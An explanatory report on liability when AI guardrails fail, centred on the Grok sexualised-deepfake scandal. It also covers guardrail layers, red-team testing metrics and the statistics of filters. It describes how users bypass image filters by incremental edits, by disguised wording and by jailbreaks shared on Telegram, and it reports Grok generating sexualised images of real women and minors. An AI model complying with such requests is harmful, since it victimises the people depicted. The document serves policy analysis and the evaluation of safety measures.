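# Who is liable when an AI system's guardrails fail and it produces illegal content: developer, deployer or user

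## Who are the developer, the deployer and the user, and what counts as a guardrail failure?

Generative AI models produce text, images, video and computer code on request. Some people request things that are illegal to make or that would help with a crime, so the companies that sell these models add guardrails, which are measures meant to stop them from producing forbidden output. Guardrails sometimes fail. In December 2025, for example, users of the chatbot Grok generated thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Courts and legislatures are still working out who should be liable for such output. The main candidates are the developer, the deployer and the user.

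The developer is the company that trains a model and decides what it can do. The deployer offers the model to the public in an app or a service. The user is the person who asks for the output. One firm is often both developer and deployer, and product names tend to hide this. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the technologies behind non-consensual intimate images. It points out that "Grok" is the name of both a family of models and the chatbot through which people use them, and that the chatbot posts its pictures directly in comment threads on the social network X. A headline about Grok may therefore concern a model, an interface or a distribution channel.

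The EU AI Act uses some of these terms differently. Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "deployer" as whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. So a company that licenses a model and sells a chatbot under its own brand is a deployer in the ordinary sense above but a provider under the Act. An advertising agency that makes pictures for clients with an image generator is ordinarily a user, but the Act calls it a deployer. A man who "undresses" a photograph of his neighbour at home is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the Act's duties on deployers do not apply to him.

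### Who controls what

How much each party can do about a bad request depends largely on where the model runs and who runs it. Most cases fall into one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sees requests | Who can change the model | Who can filter outputs | Who can ban users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company builds and offers the model | That company | That company | That company | That company |
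| A developer licenses the model to an outside app | The app company, and usually the developer | The developer | Both companies | The app company; the developer can cut off the whole app and sometimes one user |
| The developer releases the weights openly | Only whoever runs the copy | Anyone with a copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, if users run their own copies |
| Someone builds an app for an illegal purpose | The app's operator | The operator, if it runs its own copy | The operator | The operator |

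A company that builds and hosts its own model controls all of its safeguards, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. OpenAI monitors what people upload and request, and any change it makes to the model or the filters reaches all users.

Licensing splits the levers up. The outside app sends its users' requests to the developer's model through an API, a connection that lets one program call another. OpenAI's arrangements show how the split works in practice. Since GPT-5 the company has sorted requests by risk, as OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains to its business customers. If an app's traffic repeatedly crosses a high threshold, the app company gets an error and a warning email, and if the traffic continues, usually for seven days, it loses access to the model. The app company can also attach a coded identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI block one person and leave the rest of the app running.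 But the identifier is optional, and the block works only if the app company stops that person from opening a new account. OpenAI currently describes these individual blocks as a response to suspicious biological and chemical activity. For sexual material involving children it has a different routine, set out in OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025): it tells the app company about the offending user, gives the company a chance to ban that user, and bans the app if a persistent pattern goes unremedied. (OpenAI calls the app companies "developers", which does not help.)

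When an app uses a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may not see the traffic at all. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. It runs copies of the models in accounts that the developers cannot enter, and AWS's *Data protection* page states that developers have no access to customers' prompts or the model's answers. A developer may therefore have no direct way of knowing that the refusals it trained into the model have stopped working. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* policy makes the customer, in this case the app's operator, responsible for what its end users type and what the model generates. AWS also does some checking itself. With most OpenAI models, for instance, an automated classifier flags some traffic, which AWS keeps for up to 30 days.

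The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work, so anyone can download, run and alter them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stress that publishing the weights is irreversible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a file down, which deters casual misusers, but nobody can recall the copies already on people's computers or make their owners install a fix. Anyone who retrains the weights and publishes the result also becomes a developer, so there can be several developers between the original company and the user.

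The last arrangement is an app whose selling point is its forbidden output. Typical examples are "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Their operators could see every request and filter every picture, but their business depends on not doing so. Ding and colleagues found that the apps advertise their use of generative AI without naming the underlying model, so it is often unclear who developed it. Some of the models have open weights that somebody has altered for the purpose. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, counted 23,947 image models that were on eight sharing sites and advertised by their makers for harmful services. About 12% remained accessible after their original host had banned them, and two companies offered 3,930 of the 23,947 through APIs. The count includes separate versions and copies of the same model. It also includes a great deal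 of legal pornography and copyright infringement, because "harmful" means contrary to the sites' own policies. The researchers put 1,105 of the models in a category for minors in sexual contexts.

### The layers of a guardrail

A guardrail usually consists of several layers. The first is the choice of training data, from which developers remove material that would teach a model something dangerous. Image generators trained on pictures of naked people, for example, are well suited to making fake nudes. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples can protect a model against later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. This protection matters most for open-weight models, because their other layers are easy to remove. However, filtering at this scale is expensive and error-prone, and Ding and colleagues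 cite research in which models could produce child abuse imagery even after their developers had filtered the data.

Refusal training comes next. People rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer, so that it learns to decline certain requests. Developers then attack the model themselves and train it on the attacks that succeed. Because this method needs examples, developers can train only against tricks they know about, and attackers keep finding others. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourcing effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

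Filters are separate from the model and check its inputs and outputs. Two main techniques detect child abuse images. Hash matching compares a file with digital fingerprints of known images, while a classifier, itself a small AI model, estimates whether an unfamiliar file is of the same kind. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company uses both, along with human review and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but filters use computing power and some attacks defeat them.

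When a company catches someone trying to misuse its AI system, it can still act against their account. OpenAI bans users who try to generate or upload child abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Some of those users return under new accounts.

Only someone who trains or retrains a model can choose its training data or teach it to refuse requests. The developer, the deployer or both can be responsible for filters and bans, so each company may assume that the other is handling them.

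### How guardrails fail

A guardrail failure happens when forbidden output reaches the user. If the model complies with a forbidden request but a filter blocks the resulting image, one layer has failed but the guardrail as a whole has held. Companies also forbid much content that is legal, so only some guardrail failures involve liability for illegal content. OpenAI, for example, prohibits material that promotes unhealthy dieting to minors.

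A guardrail can be missing because nobody built one for a particular kind of request. It can be too weak to stop even a plainly worded request. A user can bypass it, which is called jailbreaking, by disguising a request or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces. Or someone can remove it, typically by retraining an open-weight model until it no longer refuses.

The type of failure suggests who may be responsible. A missing or weak guardrail points to the companies, and a bypassed one to the user who bypassed it. A removed guardrail points to whoever altered the model, but also raises the question of whether the original developer should have released it in a form that was so easy to alter. It can be hard to tell whether a guardrail was weak or bypassed. Chatbots are more prone to harmful behaviour in languages that are scarce in their training data, so someone who writes a request in such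 a language might be trying to evade the guardrail or might just be using their mother tongue. A product can also fail in more than one way at once. Many of the Grok users simply asked the chatbot to put a woman in a bikini, while a Telegram channel with thousands of members was working out jailbreaks for the same system.

### Content that is illegal in itself, and help that becomes illegal

Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is the clearest example of output that is illegal in itself. In the United States it is a crime to create or possess it for any purpose. OpenAI complains that this rules out using even simulated CSAM in red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. In Germany, making realistic CSAM is also a crime in itself, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), a study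 by computer scientists, legal scholars and public prosecutors. Germany does not punish making a drawn or cartoon-like image that the user does not intend to share, so even for CSAM, what is illegal varies by country.

Guardrails are harder to design for hacking advice than for CSAM. A filter for CSAM can work from the image alone. An explanation of a software flaw, however, is the same text whether the reader wants to repair the flaw or exploit it, and the crime usually lies in what the reader does next. A filter for hacking advice would therefore have to take into account the user's purpose, which is often unclear from the request.

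Fake nudes of adults are an intermediate case, because their legality depends on consent and, under some laws, on publication. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 prohibits distributing such images without consent. A Texas statute of the same year makes it an offence to create them.

### What "liable" can mean

Criminal liability means punishment by the state, and for serious offences a prosecutor normally has to prove intent or knowledge. In German law, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues read it, the user who requests CSAM is the main offender and the people responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the offence. Only individuals can be held criminally liable there, not the company itself.

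Negligence is a civil claim in which an injured person seeks compensation from someone who failed to take reasonable care. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a developer whose logs or risk assessments identified a danger as if it knew of the danger, so a company's own records can count against it. The user's later actions may limit the developer's share of liability.

Under strict product liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but must show that the product was defective, for instance in its design, and that the defect caused the harm. Whether software counts as a product has been disputed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that the EU's recent Product Liability Directive settles this by including software and AI systems.

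Regulatory fines go to the state, and a regulator can impose them without waiting for a victim to sue. The maximum fine under the EU AI Act is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025).

### The main positions

American policy proposals differ on whether developers should be responsible for what their users do. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, while leaving in place general laws such as those prohibiting CSAM. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, which the law firm Latham & Watkins compares with that framework, would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers.

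Legal writers also disagree. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) argued that free-speech protection, the difficulty of proving knowledge and, in some cases, immunity for online services would make it hard to hold developers or deployers liable in the United States. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that regulators should act against a model's capacity to produce unlawful output on demand, as well as against the people who use it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would place liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and on several parties where several can reduce it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* proposes joint and several liability, under which a victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the careless deployers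 and users. This proposal covers only unintentional harm, so it would not apply to someone who set out to make an illegal image.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) asked members of the public who should deal with the harms of generative AI, which is a looser question than who should pay for them. Of the participants, 29.5% thought the job should not fall to any single party, and 11.6% named end users.

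## What did Grok produce, and how did its maker respond?

When the scandal began, two sister companies were behind Grok: xAI, Elon Musk's AI firm, which trained the models, and X Corp., which ran the social network X. People could use the chatbot through a Grok feature inside X, through xAI's own app and website, or by tagging @Grok, an X account that xAI operated. Pictures made through the feature, app or website stayed private unless the user shared a link, while @Grok's were public from the start. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes this arrangement, drawing on the companies' written answers.

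### The image editor and the first wave

xAI added image generation to @Grok in March 2025 and image editing about a month later. Users could then reply to a stranger's photograph and ask for changes. In July xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping the person's face recognisable. A "Spicy" mode for sexual content followed in August, according to TechSpot (2026). On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Clicking it took the user to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

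The button made editing easier, but most of the public trouble came through @Grok, which had been able to edit photographs for eight months. On 28 December the account posted an apology for an image of two girls in sexualised clothing, and gave their ages as 12 to 16. The companies say they began investigating that day. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it.

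*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the New York Times, reported that Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December. The trend was already under way, so the timing doesn't prove that Musk caused the rise, but he was drawing attention to the feature three days after his companies say they had started investigating its misuse. Users asked @Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually. Some of the women were actresses or influencers, and others seem to have been ordinary users of X.

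### How many images?

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023 over earlier research on X. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of these as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. Scaled up to the full set, those counts give estimates of 3,002,712 and 23,338.

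The multiplication is right, and the sample is large enough that the three million figure has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for sexualised images of children is less certain because it rests on only 101 sampled pictures, each representing about 231 images on X. The standard error of a count like that is roughly its square root, or 10, so a 95% interval runs from about 81 to 121 sampled pictures. Multiplying by 231 gives an estimate of 23,000 images, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. News reports often turned the estimate into one sexualised image of a child every 41 seconds; the same interval gives a range of one every 34 to 51 seconds.

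That interval accounts only for sampling error. CCDH used AI to help classify the images, and age is hard to judge from a picture. If the process wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the images that did not show children, that would account for about 20 of the 101. It could also have missed some images of children.

CCDH's definition of a sexual image matters more than the margin of error in its estimate of three million sexualised images. It counted any image that showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini fits that definition. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the prompts, or determined whether the people shown had consented. The number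 of illegal images could therefore be much lower than three million.

The New York Times counted only images of women and got a lower number. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH also counted men and children, so the two results are reasonably consistent. A third group, AI Forensics, found people in minimal attire in over half of some 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January.

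Nobody has a comparable figure for private use. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count harmful images from its own app and website. X Corp. could give only the number of posts it had removed after reports from users in Canada, which was 126 by 6 March.

### What the companies changed

X's first official response, on 3 January, put the responsibility on users. X promised to remove illegal content and suspend the accounts behind it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) pointed out that the response included no apology and announced no changes to Grok. Posts from @Grok were more contrite in tone. Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026) quoted one the same day: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." It is unclear whether a chatbot's post should count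 as an admission by the company that operates it.

On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), xAI limited @Grok's image generation to paying subscribers of X. The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism (2026) noted that paying subscribers could still undress strangers in images, and that anyone could still do this for free on the web version.

X announced two technical limits on 14 January. The first was that @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user, anywhere. The second was that X would block users from generating images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" (Channels TV, 2026), but only where such images are illegal.

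Accounts differ on how far the January measures reached. xAI told the commissioner that it had stopped @Grok from producing sexualised deepfakes on 8 January and had extended the block to Grok inside X and to Grok's own app and website on 14 January. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not cover the app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. By then @Grok was ignoring most requests to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Both accounts could be true if xAI had installed a filter that didn't work very well.

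In March X Corp. claimed that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that it was unclear what total had halved. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) provide a better measure in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041, a user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 of those cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture; excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

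The 65% and 3% figures are not directly comparable, because CCDH counted any picture of someone in swimwear, whatever the user had asked for. But the study does show that confirmed cases continued steadily after the January limits. They came from 839 users, and 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases. The study also suggests a fairly simple remedy, which is to ban each user after a first confirmed case. That would have prevented about 45% of the cases, provided that nobody came back under a new account.

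xAI went on tightening the product. It stopped free users from making images in the Imagine section of its own app and website, and it told the commissioner that it had improved its detection of minors and of requests to remove clothing. Even so, Salvatico (2026), in *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos*, reported in June on an investigation that found Grok still generating and hosting pornographic deepfakes of celebrities and politicians.

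### Which guardrails failed

Grok had guardrails before December. The companies listed rules against sexualising children and against depicting people "in a pornographic manner", filters on prompts and outputs, databases of known CSAM, human moderation and account bans.

Some of these safeguards were too weak. The filters included classifiers that looked for words such as "child", which are no help when a user writes only "her" under a photograph of a fourteen-year-old. A database of known images cannot recognise a picture that Grok has just made. Fontana and colleagues found that users often changed clothing, pose and transparency in small steps, so that each request looked fairly innocent by itself.

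X Corp. and xAI also had no process for checking that the person in a picture had consented. Their rules may not even have covered adults in bikinis, since a bikini is not obviously pornographic. X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of an older image model but did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026. xAI assessed Grok in general but saw no need to assess @Grok separately because, in its view, the account involved no new processing of data. The commissioner disagreed, because @Grok showed its output to everyone who could see the thread. xAI did note in its assessment that someone could use the model to make images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it treated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. xAI would find it awkward to explain that assessment in a negligence case.

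The companies told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had bypassed the safeguards by disguising their requests in harmless-sounding language. This certainly happened, but it is unknown how often, because CCDH did not look at the prompts. Many other requests were plainly worded, and Grok fulfilled them. The blocks that xAI introduced in January stopped most of the bikini requests, which suggests that it could have built something similar before launch. The commissioner reached much the same conclusion and added that the companies took more than ten days to introduce technical measures after they learned of the problem.

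### Blocks and investigations

By the second week of January, TechSpot had already listed six countries with investigations under way, including India, Australia and Brazil.

| Place | What the authorities did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January and restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January and restored access on 23 January |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok on 16 January and lifted the block on 21 January |
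| France | Ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on 2 January; investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a wider case |
| United Kingdom | The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January; the data protection regulator opened its own on 3 February |
| European Union | The Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January |
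| Ireland | The data protection regulator opened an investigation in February; police had 244 investigations under way by early March |
| Canada | The privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 15 January and found violations on 11 June |
| United States | California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January; 35 state attorneys general asked xAI on 23 January to stop the deepfakes |
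| Japan | The government asked X for improvements on 9 January |
| India, Australia, Brazil | Opened investigations in January |

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok after the paywall and before the technical limits, so they evidently did not think that charging for the feature had solved the problem. None of the three blocks lasted much longer than three weeks, and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs after the company added or promised safeguards. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which SpaceX warned investors that inquiries into such images could lead to its losing access to certain markets, "which has occurred in the past".

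### The position in late 2026

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, made that disclosure because it had become the parent of both xAI and X Corp. on 2 February 2026. xAI became SpaceXAI in July and SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence) in October, so documents from that year may use three names for the same developer. X Corp. remains a separate company within the group.

SpaceX kept Spicy mode as a selling point. According to MLex (2026), the company told investors in its May filing that the mode carried "heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery".

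Oregon and Virginia sued the group on 23 November. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate red teaming before release, adequate filters on prompts and outputs, independent evaluation, and effective monitoring of how users got round its restrictions (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). It also cites a rise in the number of reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X Corp. sent to the American clearing house, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. However, the companies had begun sweeping X for illegal material on 28 December, so some of the increase may have come from looking harder.

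SpaceXSI answered that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said its classifiers now check every prompt before Grok makes an image and every output afterwards. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* that the company had already sued one user in July over sexualised images of adults and children.

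It is still unclear whether the newer safeguards work. The Canadian commissioner had asked the companies to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that it was safe. In June, the commissioner recorded that they had refused and had not yet shown that their safeguards were effective. The companies did agree to quarterly progress reports and an annual outside audit of all three versions of Grok.

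## How are guardrails tested, and what can a test show?

To show the Canadian commissioner that Grok's safeguards work, xAI would have to test them. In such a test, the tester sends the system requests that it ought to refuse and counts how often it complies. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the requests and judging the answers, and a company that tests its own product has a lot of freedom in both.

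### The steps of a test

Testers first write a policy that states what the system must not produce. A badly written policy can make the whole test misleading. A tester who applied xAI's 2025 rules literally might have passed every picture of a stranger in a bikini, and Grok could have earned an excellent score just before the scandal.

Testers next collect requests. Some should ask for forbidden content, both openly and in disguise. Others should be harmless but similar to the forbidden ones. For a filter on sexual images, these could include requests for a diagram for a breastfeeding leaflet or a swimwear advertisement with an adult model. The harmless requests are needed because a system that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

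The testers then run the requests through either the bare model or the whole product, including its filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's image generator, describes a test of the whole product. One AI model checks each request before generation starts. A second checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and then the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI records a failure only when a forbidden image gets past all the checks. That is a sensible measure for ChatGPT's own users, but an outside company can learn little from it about how the same model would behave behind different filters.

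Tests often produce thousands of results, so the grader is usually another AI model. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) sent 84 test cases to each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and used a fairly typical scoring system. A refusal scores zero for harm. For any other answer to a forbidden request, the grader gives up to four points each for how specific, usable and convincing the harmful content is, then divides the total by twelve. A vague answer with one point on each scale scores 0.25, and a complete set of instructions scores 1.

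AI graders make mistakes, and they can favour longer answers or answers from their own family of models. Eslamimehr therefore hid each model's name and had a competitor's model grade its answers, but the graders returned usable judgments on only 375 of the 794 answers. Small errors matter when failures are rare, because a grader that misjudges one picture in a hundred cannot reliably measure a failure rate of one in two hundred.

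Red teaming follows the fixed list. People, or other AI models, look at what the system refused and change their approach until they get past the guardrails. The company fixes what they found and runs the original requests again, because a fix can open a new gap or start blocking harmless requests. OpenAI describes its work on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as this kind of cycle, with internal and external testers.

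Testing continues after launch, when the company monitors live use. Classifiers flag suspicious requests and outputs, human reviewers look at some of them, and users send in complaints. Monitoring can pick up misuse that no tester thought of, but a filter cannot flag images it fails to recognise. A company can partly make up for this by having people check a random sample of the traffic that nothing flagged.

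### What the testers measure

The attack success rate is the share of test attempts that produce forbidden output. It depends heavily on what the tester counts as an attempt. Suppose a red team has 100 forbidden goals, tries ten wordings of each, and succeeds with exactly one wording for 20 of the goals. The team can report a success rate of 2% (20 of 1,000 attempts) or 20% (20 of 100 goals). Both figures are correct, but a company would prefer to publish the lower one.

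The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Eslamimehr found low rates of harmful compliance across the models, which differed mainly in how helpful they were with harmless requests and how well they steered people towards a safe alternative. Comparing only attack success rates would not have shown most of these differences.

A third measure is effort, usually the time a skilled attacker needs to break a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, times its experts as they look for a "universal jailbreak". *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, describes this as a reusable recipe for getting accurate harmful information over many exchanges, rather than a trick that makes a model say something toxic once. The institute counts a jailbreak as successful only if the answers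 are nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards.

The effort needed to break a safeguard is often more informative than the attack success rate. If experts always succeed in the end, every product has a success rate of 100%, but a safeguard that takes a specialist seven hours to break will still stop most people.

### Recent results

Experts have so far always managed to get past the guardrails eventually. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems, and the institute found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. For certain kinds of request, though, one model took about 40 times as much expert work to break as another released six months earlier. Davies gives the times as seven hours for the newer model and ten minutes for the older one.

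Protection also varied with the subject. Davies reports that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute found malicious requests that models answered without a jailbreak. Companies had put most of their effort into stopping biological weapons, so a good result on that subject is weak evidence that a model will block fake nudes.

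The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability accounting for only about 10% of the variation. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work the company puts into building and testing them. This matters for liability because it makes a weak guardrail look more like a choice about spending than a limit of the technology.

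Tests in 2026 of whether models would help with hacking had similar results. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final version worked because of a configuration problem. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing up to launch, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. Some took only hours to find, though the testers had much more access than an ordinary user has.

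OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters outside the model may stop some of the attacks it did not refuse. This is a large improvement against attacks OpenAI already had in its collection, but it doesn't show how long Astra would hold out against an expert inventing new ones.

The system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives the most detailed figures for images. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and ran them through two versions of the new product, Sunburst and Flare, and through its predecessor. Across all categories, 1.09% of the prompts got a forbidden picture past Sunburst's safeguards, compared with 1.64% for the older product. The results for sexual content were as follows:

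| Product | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown | Smallest count that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% | 4 of 193 |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% | 2 of 193 |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1 of 193 |

OpenAI published only the percentages. The last column is calculated from them using 193 prompts, the smallest number that could produce all nine figures. If that was the real number, the 0.52% failure rate represents a single picture, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 2.9%, and the apparent fourfold improvement on the older product is the difference between four failures and one. OpenAI ran its own statistical test and found no significant difference in forbidden pictures shown in any category.

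As the "blocked" column shows, Sunburst blocked only 16% of the violence and gore prompts and turned 83% into safe pictures. The proportions were nearly reversed for sexual prompts, so this product's protection against sexual images consists mostly of blocking. Anyone who obtained such a model without the blocking layers would be missing most of the guardrail.

### How much a clean result proves

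Suppose a company sends its image generator 3,000 forbidden requests and gets no forbidden pictures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each request had a probability p of getting through, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% when p is higher than about 0.1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 0.1%. But at that rate, a million forbidden requests would produce about 1,000 failures.

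OpenAI's card lists a failure rate of 0.00% for extremist images, but the percentages in that category could come from a test of as few as 39 prompts. No failures in 39 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the forbidden requests that real users make. Three thousand rewordings of the same thirty requests provide much less evidence than three thousand different requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about the company's tests of whether the model behaves as intended, stating that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

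Small rates matter because the products are so big. People make more than three billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, by the company's own count, which The Next Web reported. If one request in 100,000 were forbidden, that would be 30,000 a week, and a failure rate of 0.1% would let 30 through. (Multiplying three billion by the 1.09% in the system card would give a frightening number and a meaningless one. OpenAI chose its test prompts to cause trouble, and nearly all real requests are innocent.)

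Because most requests are lawful, even an accurate filter can block more lawful requests than illegal ones. If 0.5% of a million requests are illegal, a filter that catches 99% of the illegal requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones will block 4,950 illegal requests and 9,950 lawful ones.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal requests | 4,950 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Lawful requests | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |

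The filter misses 50 illegal requests and blocks 9,950 lawful ones. Two-thirds of the requests it blocks are lawful, even though it classifies 99% of each kind correctly. That share rises as illegal requests become rarer. If only 0.05% of requests were illegal, the filter would block about twenty lawful requests for every illegal one it caught. A company that banned or reported users based on this filter alone would mostly be punishing innocent people.

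The company can usually make the filter stricter or more lenient. A stricter setting would let fewer than 50 illegal requests through but would wrongly refuse more than 9,950 lawful ones. Most companies would presumably accept that for CSAM. But many lawful requests about computer security come from people trying to repair software, and blocking them also does some harm.

Adding a second filter helps less than one might hope, because filters from the same company often share training data and definitions and so tend to miss the same things. If two filters each miss 1% of illegal requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only one illegal request in 10,000 gets past both. Eslamimehr's formula puts the chance of a miss at no more than γ + (1 − γ) × the product of the separate miss rates, where γ is the probability of a situation in which all the filters may fail together. With two 1% filters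 and a γ of 0.5%, the limit is about 0.51%, some fifty times higher than one in 10,000. Adding more filters of the same sort can't bring that limit below 0.5%. Adding a filter built by a different company from different data might, because it could reduce γ.

### Why determined users do better than test sets

A test set is fixed, but a user who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and the user may well do better than that, because each refusal gives a hint about what the filter detects. The Grok users who changed clothing, pose and transparency in small steps were doing a crude form of red teaming. Once one person shares a working method in a Telegram channel, everyone there can use it, and the average success rate measured in the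 laboratory no longer applies to them.

Fixed tests often try each prompt only once, but generative models are partly random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on the fifth try. Eslamimehr's study used a single answer per prompt, with no earlier conversation and no tools, and he cautions that its low rates are not an upper limit on the help a user could get. A test also becomes less informative if the developer has trained the model on the attacks it contains, because the score can rise without much change in how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

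Expert red teaming probably overstates the risk from casual users, whereas the fixed test probably understates the risk from determined ones. The institute's testers are specialists with hours to spend, and they sometimes get non-public information about the safeguards. An ordinary user has none of these advantages and may lose the account partway through an attempt. A jailbreak that takes such a team six hours therefore doesn't show that a casual user could do the same.

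Outside testers, such as journalists or state investigators, can open an account and type in plain requests, as in Virginia's checks of Grok. They see only a small part of the product's behaviour, but if a plain request gets past the guardrails, the company can hardly blame a sophisticated attacker.

### Can any guardrail be perfect?

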